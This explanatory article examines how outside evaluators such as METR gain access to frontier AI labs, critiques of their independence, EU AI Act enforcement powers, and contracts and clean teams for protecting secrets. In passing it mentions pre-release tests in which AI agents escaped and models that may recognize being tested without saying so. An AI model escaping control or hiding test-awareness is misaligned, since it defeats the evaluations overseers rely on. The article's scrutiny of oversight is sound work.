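The rules can also delay publication of an auditor's findings. In September OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessments, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Security researchers often accept such delays, because announcing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. The case for delay is weaker when an auditor finds that a company's risk estimate is wrong, since an attacker can't do much with that and the public may need to know it quickly.

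Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to create it, and thinks the company chose credible partners. But he argues that the programme plainly falls short of Altman's promise. That seems right on the published terms, because six people with pre-approved contacts and no access to Slack have less access than an employee. Transluce also says its own access falls short of the promise.

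### How much a bank examiner resembles an embedded evaluator

Anthropic compares METR's team to resident bank examiners, officials whom regulators station inside the largest banks. A bank knows more about its own risks than outsiders do, and the examiners are there to warn others before those risks threaten the public. The examiners also see the secrets of several competing banks.

Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with "No," and makes four main objections.

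- **Social ties.** METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with similar ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.
- **Staffing.** METR has told journalists that it has about 35 employees, whereas Anthropic has thousands. Gyges doubts that so few people could even record what the company does.
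- **Money.** METR refuses payment from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. Gyges also traces $10 million of its funding through a RAND programme to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.
- **Authority.** Banks can't opt out of supervision. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR's staff know it.

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for this work but does accept access and tokens, the units in which companies sell use of their models. METR reported in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, so it doesn't depend on AI companies for money. It is harder to avoid depending on them for access, because an evaluator of closed models has nothing to evaluate if all the companies refuse.

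Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms and before METR's critical assessments came out. Those assessments weaken the claim that METR will be too friendly to criticise Anthropic, but they don't address the point about authority, because Anthropic broadly agreed with the findings and had little reason to end the arrangement over them. A finding that could stop a profitable release would test that point.

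In this arrangement, METR is probably closer to a reviewer with privileged access than to a regulator, because it can't order a company to produce a document, delay a model or pay a fine. It can tell the public what it found and what it wasn't allowed to see, which is useful as long as the company wants to keep its reputation for openness.

Anthropic seems to accept part of this criticism. It says evaluators should hold no shares in a company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially or operationally. In the long run, it would like pooled funds or governments to pay for evaluations, but neither kind of funding exists yet, so it is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for a separate evaluation partnership. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments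 could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

In the same article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, stresses expertise and consistent methods as well as access, and notes that reproducing a test may require a model's weights. This is a weakness of embedded evaluations, because other researchers can't simply rerun them. A second team of evaluators could check the most important tests by repeating them on the company's machines, without the company releasing the weights.

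### What the law requires

In the European Union, developers of the most capable models can sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, so in practice the developer interprets it first. On Charnock and colleagues' reading, a company could give evaluators state-of-the-art access (AL2) without showing them any activations. The wording also allows an evaluator to argue that access is appropriate only if it is enough to answer the question, and that some questions about whether a model recognizes a test without saying so require activations.

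Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model without relying on the Code. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an API or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The article doesn't mention activations, but that wording seems broad enough to cover an interface that returns them. The Commission has been able to enforce these powers since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's access to the market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

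These powers make the Commission much more like a bank supervisor than METR is, because a company can't simply send the Commission's experts away. A private auditor can use the powers only if the Commission appoints it. The Act also exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which agents escaped. If they are right, the law is weakest on unreleased models, which are among the main things embedded evaluators go inside companies to examine.

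American developers give evaluators access because they have promised to. Anthropic says companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. The pledge leaves open how much access those partners must get. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, though not Altman's promise. A company can therefore apparently keep the pledge without letting most of its assessors see any internals.

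### What contracts and clean teams can prevent

When evaluators work on the company's machines, what they learn is more likely to leak than the activations are. Companies deal with this risk partly by contract and partly by limiting who knows what. Anthropic admits only a small METR team under an enforceable contract, and the rest of METR can't see the team's work, even researchers working with Anthropic on something else. Companies planning a merger similarly use a **clean team** to study a competitor's figures without letting their own sales staff see them. OpenAI's rules include cool-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

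A contract works mainly by deterrence. Suppose an evaluator could gain *G* by selling a secret, the chance of being caught and punished is *p*, and the penalty is *L*. Someone who cares only about money will keep the secret if

*p* × *L* > *G*

If a secret is worth $10 million to a buyer and an auditor who sells it has a one in four chance of being caught (both figures are invented), the penalty would have to exceed $40 million to deter the sale. Few individuals could pay that. Even METR's $71 million in new commitments is less than the $78 million GPT-4 reportedly cost to train, so a developer couldn't expect an evaluator to compensate it for a stolen frontier model.

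People also fear prison and losing their careers, and most evaluators presumably don't want to steal anything. Logs raise *p* by helping the company prove who took a file. Contracts are therefore fairly effective against deliberate copying of weights or recorded activations by a known person.

They are less effective against the know-how that evaluators may carry from one company to another, because the first company would find it very hard to prove where an idea came from. Clean teams reduce this risk by limiting how many people have that know-how. But METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, and with about 35 employees it can't form many separate teams. Strict separation also stops colleagues from checking each other's reasoning, so it may make the audit worse.

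Liability under a contract doesn't deter an outside attacker, who hasn't signed it, and does little to prevent accidents, though it can make an evaluator more careful. The contract can also require approved computers, prompt reporting of breaches and deletion of data. These measures reduce the chance of a leak but can't undo one, so it makes sense to rely on contracts only for things whose loss would be damaging but survivable, which excludes the weights.

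Contracts can also protect evaluators. A fixed term would make it harder for a company to end an assessment over awkward findings, and giving evaluators the right to announce that their access had ended early would make it embarrassing for the company to cut them off. The company could still break the agreement and accept the consequences, so a contract is a weaker guarantee of access than a law.
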